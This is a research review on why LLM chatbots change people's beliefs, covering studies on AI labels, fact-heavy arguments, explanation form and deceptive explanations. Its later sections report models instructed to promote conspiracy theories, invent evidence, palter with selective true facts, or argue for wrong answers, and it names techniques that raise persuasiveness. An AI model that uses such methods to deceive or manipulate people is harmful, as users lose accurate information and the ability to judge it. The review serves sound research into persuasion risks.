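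Another participant called the conversation ridiculous and wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Tomaino and Jung attribute the AI's advantage to a similar belief, but the chatbot had failed to persuade this participant. People who see no point in arguing can become more willing to listen, but they can also give up on the conversation. One participant told the chatbot to "take a hike". Someone with only a preference about when to exercise may be more willing to listen than someone who feels that a chatbot is attacking their worldview.

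The transcripts cannot show whether these participants argued less than they would have with a person, because DebunkBot's users had no human partner for comparison. Ballot and colleagues made that comparison in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and had them discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The same LLM argued against the theory, either labelled as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

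The researchers expected less counterarguing under the AI label because they thought people would feel less social pressure from a machine, and so less reactance. But participants felt a greater threat to their freedom to decide when the chatbot was labeled an AI than when it was labeled a human (*d* = 0.26). They also reported slightly more counterarguing under the AI label, though this difference could be chance (*d* = 0.20, *p* = .06). The AI label also made the chatbot less persuasive.

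The findings may clash with Tomaino and Jung's partly because the researchers measured counterarguing differently. Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had thought of disagreements or looked for flaws, which includes silent objections. Tomaino and Jung counted what people typed. An AI label might make people type fewer objections even if they think of just as many. But that would not explain why the AI persuaded people more in one set of experiments and less in the other. The importance of the topic may matter here, since people who distrust vaccines have more reason to defend their view than people who like to exercise in the morning.

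The difference may also depend on who the human partner is. Among 955 people in Boissin and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. People may not expect to change an expert's mind either, in which case Tomaino and Jung's explanation predicts little difference between an AI and an expert.

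### Losing face to a machine

People may also resist persuasion because conceding is embarrassing. Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed, distinguishes positive face, the desire for approval, from negative face, the desire for autonomy. A correction can threaten both, since it implies that the person was wrong and presses them to change. Conceding to a machine might be easier because no other person wins the argument or thinks less of the loser. This would give machines an advantage even if people considered them biased.

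Some indirect evidence supports this idea. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worried less about being judged by a computer and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. They also point to users who discuss stigmatised topics with chatbots because chatbots do not seem to judge them.

A chatbot can openly take a side and still spare people's feelings, because not judging a person is different from being neutral about a topic. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories, makes this distinction when it classifies people's own reasons for being persuaded. It counts remarks that the AI was unbiased or neutral under credibility, and remarks that the AI was nonjudgmental or respected a view it disagreed with under empathy.

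*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. This would be expected if people find it easier to concede to a machine, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Some participants may have decided their opponent was an AI because they found its case impressive.

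The more direct evidence points the other way. Ballot and colleagues' participants felt more threat to face from the chatbot when they thought it was an AI (*d* = 0.24, *p* = .02). Once the researchers accounted for participants' initial belief in the conspiracy theory, how neutral the chatbot seemed and how much it threatened their freedom, threat to face had no clear relationship with how strongly they believed the theory afterwards. So threat to face does not seem to explain who changed their mind in this experiment.

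However, the measure was only a rough proxy for the embarrassment of conceding. It consisted of four statements adapted from a scale for threats to social identity, including one about whether the replies had undermined the participant's sense of self-worth. The researchers also had the LLM rewrite its replies to sound human, whichever label participants saw, which made them less polite than a chatbot's usual answers. People who expected a machine to be polite may have found this especially unpleasant.

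Participants also gave their final ratings in a questionnaire, so they could change their minds without admitting it to their partner. A better test would vary whether the partner sees the final rating. If machines have an advantage because people lose less face by conceding to them, that advantage should be larger when people have to concede openly.

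## What facts and explanations add

Chatbots may persuade people simply because they offer relevant facts and good reasons. If so, the same words would persuade just as well coming from a person, and people's beliefs about machines would hardly matter. This explanation is the main rival to the explanation-machine effect, and it has good support. Chatbots tend to be less persuasive when researchers forbid them to use facts, and are often more persuasive when told to use many. But a machine did the persuading in nearly all of these experiments, so they cannot show whether people would accept the same facts as readily from a person.

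### Evidence against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the idea that earlier corrections may have failed because they didn't address the particular evidence that a believer found convincing. This is a simpler explanation than the one many psychologists had accepted, which was that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, so counterevidence would have little effect. Few people know enough to address a believer's particular evidence on the spot for any theory that comes up, but an LLM can try.

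The researchers asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words, along with the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to reduce their belief by responding to that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so a typical person who started at 80 out of 100 ended at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 of them true and one misleading.

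Besides presenting evidence, the chatbot in these conversations was polite, attentive and recognisably a machine. The follow-up, *Just the Facts*, varied such features across eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants. Most changes made little difference, but the chatbot lost most or all of its effect when researchers barred it from using evidence. A polite, attentive machine is therefore not enough to change these beliefs. This fits the rival account but doesn't rule out the explanation-machine effect, since a machine that seems neutral still needs something to explain.

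A chatbot may not need many established facts to change people's minds, however. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when much about it was still unknown. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Those who discussed their theory with an LLM for five turns believed it less afterwards than a control group did (*d* = 0.38). Some of the control group had read a fact sheet about the attempt, while others had chatted with an LLM about something else. Because the figure combines these two groups, it doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet alone.

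### What makes some chatbots more persuasive

Political disputes are a different test, because both sides can usually find supporting facts. The largest study, from which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their policies, is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so drift cannot account for the results.

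The researchers varied the model's size, extra training and instructions, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source LLMs | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial LLMs | 9.8 | 0.6 |
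| Training on successful persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Using personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |

*The first row is a prediction for models larger than the leading ones of early 2025.*

The reward model was a second LLM trained to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, it scored at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

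Size mattered less among commercial models, where the researchers found no reliable advantage for larger ones. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage but did not disclose how.

Personal information never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers tried. This suggests that persuasive chatbots do not depend on finding the right argument for each person. It also fits the idea that people respond similarly to the same information. Hackenburg and colleagues find support for this idea in research on human persuaders, citing experiments in which new information shifted people's political attitudes in its direction, largely regardless of their initial beliefs. Those experiments are some of the best support for the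 claim that facts would persuade people no matter who presented them.

The researchers compared eight sets of instructions. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or describing what other people think. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that researchers regard highly did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length.

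To see why the factual instructions worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Sets of instructions that produced more claims on average tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. This estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because it rests on only eight sets of instructions. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Instructions that produce more claims may also produce longer or more confident messages, so the claims themselves may not explain the whole effect.

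Even so, the figure of 0.30 points per claim allows a rough calculation. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation and shifted people by 15.9 points, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across all conversations. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would add about 5 points, most of the 6.5-point difference.

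The same calculation explains much less of the average effect. At 0.30 points each, 5.6 claims would account for only 1.7 of the 9.4 points. The first few claims may have far more effect than later ones, so the true share could be much higher. But information density seems to explain why some chatbots persuade more than others better than it explains why people change their minds at all. The rest of the average effect could come from reasons that contain no checkable fact, such as an appeal to fairness, or from what people believe about the speaker.

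Conversation also adds to the persuasive effect. When participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of chatting with it, the effect was 6.1 points, about 3 points less than in a conversation. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points. This may be partly because a conversation has room for more claims and for answers to objections. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one.

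Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that LLMs could outdo even elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage over expert humans. To the extent that this advantage comes from the information LLMs provide, it would be a content effect.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the claims that helped chatbots persuade people were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

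The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model made open-source LLMs more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

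One possible reason is that a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of solid facts that support its side. Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the experimental conditions provides stronger evidence. Conditions with more false claims did not persuade people more once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

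False claims did not seem to put people off either. Most participants could hardly have checked 20 claims during a short chat, so they had to judge the information by how it looked. This complicates the rival account, because if people respond to anything that looks like evidence, their trust in the speaker may still matter. Trust is one of the few things they can use to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar statistic.

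### Voters in three countries

Voters who have already chosen a candidate may be harder to move than people asked about an unfamiliar policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results are also evidence for the weak claim.

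The American conversations moved people by about 2.9 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference. This is small compared with the effects on British policy attitudes, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that it is larger than the average effect of political advertising. The chatbots had more influence when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality, and more influence on people who initially opposed the candidate. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

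The researchers also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. People probably had less firm opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, so new information would have more effect.

The experiments in Canada and Poland provide the best evidence on what facts add, because the researchers randomly chose which chatbots could use them. When the chatbots couldn't use facts and evidence, their effect on candidate preference fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland, according to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Stopping the chatbots from tailoring their arguments to each participant made no significant difference.

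The results for voting intentions are less consistent. Among participants who talked with a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points. When the chatbot could not use facts, the rise was 2.5 points. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots with and without facts for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. Voting intentions are a cruder measure than a 100-point scale, so the experiments may have missed real differences.

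About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy issues remained after a month. Costello and colleagues' effect on conspiracy beliefs faded less, perhaps because voters keep hearing from both sides during a campaign, while someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may hear little more about it. People may also remember an answer to their own evidence better than a list of unfamiliar statistics.

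As in the British study, accuracy did not predict persuasion. Most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, with a median rating of 90 out of 100. However, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### Fact-heavy instructions do not help every model

Forbidding a chatbot to use facts could make it less persuasive for reasons other than the missing facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that the ban may make the model perform worse in general. A model that has to keep avoiding facts may become vague or awkward. The alternative is to tell a model that is otherwise free to argue as it likes to use more facts, and see whether it becomes more persuasive.

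Chen and colleagues did this in two experiments with 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. Their chatbots argued about raising the minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some chatbots received only an instruction to persuade, and others received the exact fact-focused instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of participants who agreed with its position, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

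| Model | Plain instructions | Factual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

*The first four rows come from the first experiment and the last four from the second.*

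Factual instructions did not make the models more persuasive overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that these instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the gains in the first experiment were under one percentage point, well within the margin of error. OpenAI's models became less persuasive, and their losses were larger than those gains. GPT-5 went from being the most persuasive model with plain instructions to the least persuasive with factual ones.

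To find out why, the researchers had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. A human assistant checked 100 of them, and the ratings broadly agreed. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with attitude change. The best predictor of attitude change was a call to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition. GPT-5 used calls to action far more than other models when it had plain instructions. Participants' attitudes changed less when the model rebutted them or acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs.

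Some of these findings fit poorly with the explanation-machine effect. If chatbots persuade people by seeming neutral, one that acknowledges trade-offs should do better than one that openly takes a side by asking someone to sign a petition. But the ratings can't establish causation. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the participant already agrees, and rebut someone because they are resisting.

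The findings also limit the rival account. Models with plain instructions used facts too, so the findings don't show that facts are useless. They suggest that a chatbot can already be using about as many facts as it can use effectively, or that adding more can replace something more persuasive. The researchers also tested only two issues, and extra facts may help less on those than they usually do.

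### When readers think the author is human

Most of these participants knew they were talking with an AI, so their beliefs about machines could have influenced how they responded to its facts. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, largely removed that possibility by having Americans read a message of about 200 words in favour of a policy without telling them who had written it. Some of the messages came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and others from ordinary people competing for a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. In the second experiment, 94% of the people who read an LLM's message thought a human had written it.

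The three experiments had 4,829 participants in total. Support for a smoking ban rose by 3.6 points after people read the LLM's messages and by 3.4 points after they read messages written by humans. For an assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 and 2.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third experiment, which had no human messages, the LLM raised support for four other policies by an average of 3.2 points. So an LLM's messages can persuade people who don't know that a machine wrote them.

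Readers nevertheless thought the LLM's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages from someone who told more vivid stories. The largest differences were in storytelling (9.4 points) and anger (7.3 points). The wording differed in similar ways. The LLM used longer words and fewer negations, and it almost never wrote "I".

The calm, informed voice that people associate with an explanation can therefore come from the prose itself, even when readers don't think a machine wrote it. But the style gave the LLM no overall advantage. Bai and colleagues' mediation analysis suggests that readers responded well to the LLM's apparent logic and evidence, but also to the human writers' apparent originality, and the two effects may have cancelled out. As with Lu and colleagues' analysis, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. The experiments date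 from late 2022, and the messages were much shorter than the conversations in later studies.

Bai and colleagues did not test whether readers would have changed their views more if they had known that a machine wrote the message. Facts could be more persuasive coming from a machine because people suspect human campaigners of picking only the convenient ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* observes that reciting facts rarely changes people's minds unless a bot does it. If this difference holds up, it would be evidence against the idea that the same facts are equally persuasive from anyone. But human persuaders rarely have as many facts available, so the comparison is not yet fair.

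### Why explanations satisfy people

An explanation may also persuade people through its form. A reason can feel satisfying even if it is weak or adds nothing. Three well-known findings from psychology suggest how this could happen, although some have held up better than others.

The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People in their studies rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then wrote out, step by step, how some of them work. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings, because trying to explain the devices had made them realize how little they knew. The drop was smaller for film plots and for procedures such as baking, where people can more easily tell whether they know the steps.

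A person listening to a chatbot never has to pass this test. They may follow each sentence about how a flat tax changes behaviour and conclude that they understand tax policy. The illusion could therefore make a fluent explanation more convincing than it should be, though Rozenblit and Keil studied people's own knowledge, not persuasion.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the drop in self-rated understanding, but a related claim about politics has less support. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme positions on policies after trying to explain how those policies would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021 with three samples of between 306 and 405 people. Participants again felt they understood less, but their positions did not become more moderate.

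The second finding, from a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, concerns irrelevant scientific detail. Participants read explanations of psychological findings, some of them good and others that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations included an added sentence about brain activity that contributed nothing to the logic. People without expert training found the bad explanations much more satisfying with the brain sentence, but experts did not.

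Later experiments with larger samples reproduced this effect, and Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that it extends to other sciences. People tend to prefer an explanation that refers to a more fundamental science, such as a biological explanation that mentions chemistry, even when the reference is irrelevant. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues tested the related claim that pictures of brains make an article more convincing, and found little or no effect in experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

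An LLM can easily supply technical detail of this kind. It might explain that a tax change works through "marginal incentives" or "fiscal multipliers" without adding anything to the claim that people respond to taxes. But Weisberg's participants rated how satisfying explanations were for findings they already accepted, so the experiments don't show that irrelevant detail can persuade people of something they doubt.

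The third finding is the most famous and has the weakest support. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed. When the person gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed. When the person wanted to copy 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

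Langer's experiment had only 120 participants across six groups. Valerie Folkes revisited it in 1985 and found that people paid more attention to the content of reasons than Langer's account implied. They were more willing to help when the reason was something the person asking could not control. Even in Langer's own data, giving something that only sounds like a reason helps mainly when little is at stake. That could apply to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, who chatted about a policy they considered fairly unimportant, but changing an opinion differs from letting someone use a photocopier.

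### Testing the form of explanations with machines

Researchers don't appear to have tested any of these three effects directly in conversations where an LLM tries to change someone's political views. Apart from work on deliberately false explanations, the closest evidence is about whether people trust a machine's answers.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried a version of Langer's experiment with a program that recommended meals. Some people got a real explanation for the recommendations, some got an empty one, and the rest got none. People who got empty explanations trusted the program about as much as those who got real ones. The study had only 30 participants and did not use an LLM.

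In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. This is good evidence that the form of an LLM's explanation, and not only its content, can affect people's confidence. However, the participants were judging answers to factual questions and had no opinion of their own to defend.

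A similar effect may have occurred in the political experiments, since chatbots without facts still had some influence in Canada and Poland. But those chatbots could also have persuaded people by giving reasons, appealing to values or responding to what people told them. To isolate the effect of explanation, researchers would need to give everyone the same factual claims and vary only how the chatbot connects them. One version might list the claims as arguments for a flat tax, and another might use them to explain how a flat tax works. If the second version persuaded people more, explanation would be adding to the effect of the facts. Repeating the comparison with an author people believe to be human would show whether the extra persuasion depends on their thinking it comes from a machine.

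## When the explanation is false

If people argue back less against a machine's reasons, the harm depends on whether they can still tell good reasons from bad. People who can't must rely on the machine to be both honest and correct. Researchers have tested this ability by knowingly giving people false explanations. People caught some faults, especially when a reason plainly failed to support its conclusion, but they often accepted false answers that came with fluent explanations.

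### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

A false explanation contains a wrong verdict as well as bad reasons, and either could mislead people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans each judged 20 statements. About half of the participants judged news headlines and the rest trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Half of the feedback was wrong.

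The reasons came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In GPT-3's explanation, the headline was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour, with a stop in Raleigh, to promote its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. A reader could easily take such details as a sign that someone had looked the matter up.

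The preprint's main results and the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), cover only the 589 people who judged headlines. It may be better that they leave out the trivia items, because the preprint's example of one is mislabeled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive.

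A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case. The regression behind these figures seems to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones. If so, the figures for verdicts without reasons overstate how far people moved from their first opinion, since correct verdicts would have moved them the other way.

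False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many participants had already judged the headline correctly, so an honest explanation had less room to change their ratings.

Participants did respond to faulty logic. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid when the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones (*p* = .02). If about half of the explanations were invalid, as the researchers intended, valid ones added roughly 0.5 points to the effect of the verdict and invalid ones roughly 0.15. For true headlines the difference was similar but could be chance (*p* = .13). Readers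 can judge whether a reason supports a verdict by thinking about it, but they have to look elsewhere to check whether the bus tour exists.

Participants who did well on a short version of the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were not clearly better at resisting wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts given without reasons, but the researchers found no sign that distrust reduced the extra effect of adding reasons.

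People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback. The explanation may therefore have made them feel knowledgeable, which would fit the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

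GPT-3 wrote short explanations and could not respond to doubts. Newer models can write longer explanations and answer objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an LLM. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and took part only if they rated its likely truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly instructed the LLM to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

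The table shows how far the average participant moved towards the side the model was told to argue for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
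| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

*The first three rows come from separate experiments and the last three from the fourth.*

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it argued against them. Its usual safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. The experiments had no untreated group, but the researchers cite earlier studies in which people who chatted with an AI about something else barely changed their beliefs.

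Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any model argued for it.

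In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said the model gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it was defending a theory they already thought might be true. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one.

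The second experiment produced similar ratings. But a pooled analysis of the conversations from all four experiments in which the model followed its instructions found higher ratings for the models that argued against the theories. The misleading model's better ratings are therefore less certain than its effect on beliefs.

The bias rating is the most relevant to the explanation-machine effect. On average, participants rated the two sides about the same, near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased. So inventing evidence for one side didn't make the misleading model seem more biased, though participants didn't see it as especially neutral either.

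A correction reversed the damage. After the misleading conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then chatted with a second LLM that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants believed the second chatbot even though they had just learned that the first had misled them. But the correction came within minutes and addressed the specific claims each person had heard, which will rarely happen when someone meets a misleading chatbot in daily life.

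Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at arguing against them. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points.

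When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under this instruction, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. It persuaded people by paltering, or misleading them with true statements, such as by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A reader who checked every claim might find nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 but was at least as persuasive in favour of the theories. This fits the finding from political conversations that false claims are no more persuasive than other claims.

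The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly would not promote the theories when instructed to. It complied in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead, who were protected by the model's behaviour rather than their own judgement.

The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, whichever side the model argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Trust seems to have made people easier to persuade but no better at telling which side was right.

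### Advisers who are always wrong

Participants in these conspiracy experiments talked to each persuasive chatbot only once, but many people use the same chatbot every day and could learn how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was an LLM in the first three experiments.

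During the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in that discussion. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. In the third experiment, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser argued for a false answer.

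| | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, told the correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned to discount a bad adviser only if they found out the correct answer after each discussion. Without this feedback, they relied on an adviser that had been wrong four times about as much as on one that had been right four times. The apparent preference for the bad adviser in the last row could easily be due to chance.

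Feedback did not always fully protect people. Even after seeing the adviser fail on every question, participants who were unsure of their answer switched 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people change uncertain answers anyway.

As in Danry and colleagues' experiment, people in the third experiment were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with reasons. Of the participants who saw only a message stating the adviser's answer, 17% changed their answer on the last question, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question.

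Participants without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. When they disagreed with it during the first four discussions in the third experiment, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true, but only 48% if it was false. Yet rejecting false answers didn't make them rely on the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

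Even people who received feedback had trouble working out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9), which was the correct explanation. Learning that a machine is often wrong is therefore different from gaining persuasion knowledge, which concerns the machine's purpose.

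People were also better at spotting falsehoods when they were confident in their own answer. Across the four experiments, LLMs had almost no advantage arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood when people were 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

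Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. This differs from Danry and colleagues' result for cognitive reflection. A conversation may give careful thinkers more to examine than a single sentence does, or the two tests may measure different things.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all the discussions, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A good record helped the LLM much more than it helped a person. On the last question, 90% of people switched to the answer of an LLM that had always been right, compared with 55% for an LLM that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

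The comparison did not include an adviser who was always wrong, so it can't show whether people would abandon a bad human adviser sooner than a bad machine. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the adviser being a human or a machine, because their messages differed in length and accuracy. The LLM's messages were about four times as long, and when arguing for a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. Participants may have given human advisers less credit for being right because they explained their answers badly.

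### Catching an honest mistake

A chatbot can mislead people without being told to, by giving a wrong answer and explaining it as fluently as it would a correct one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether explanations help people catch such mistakes.

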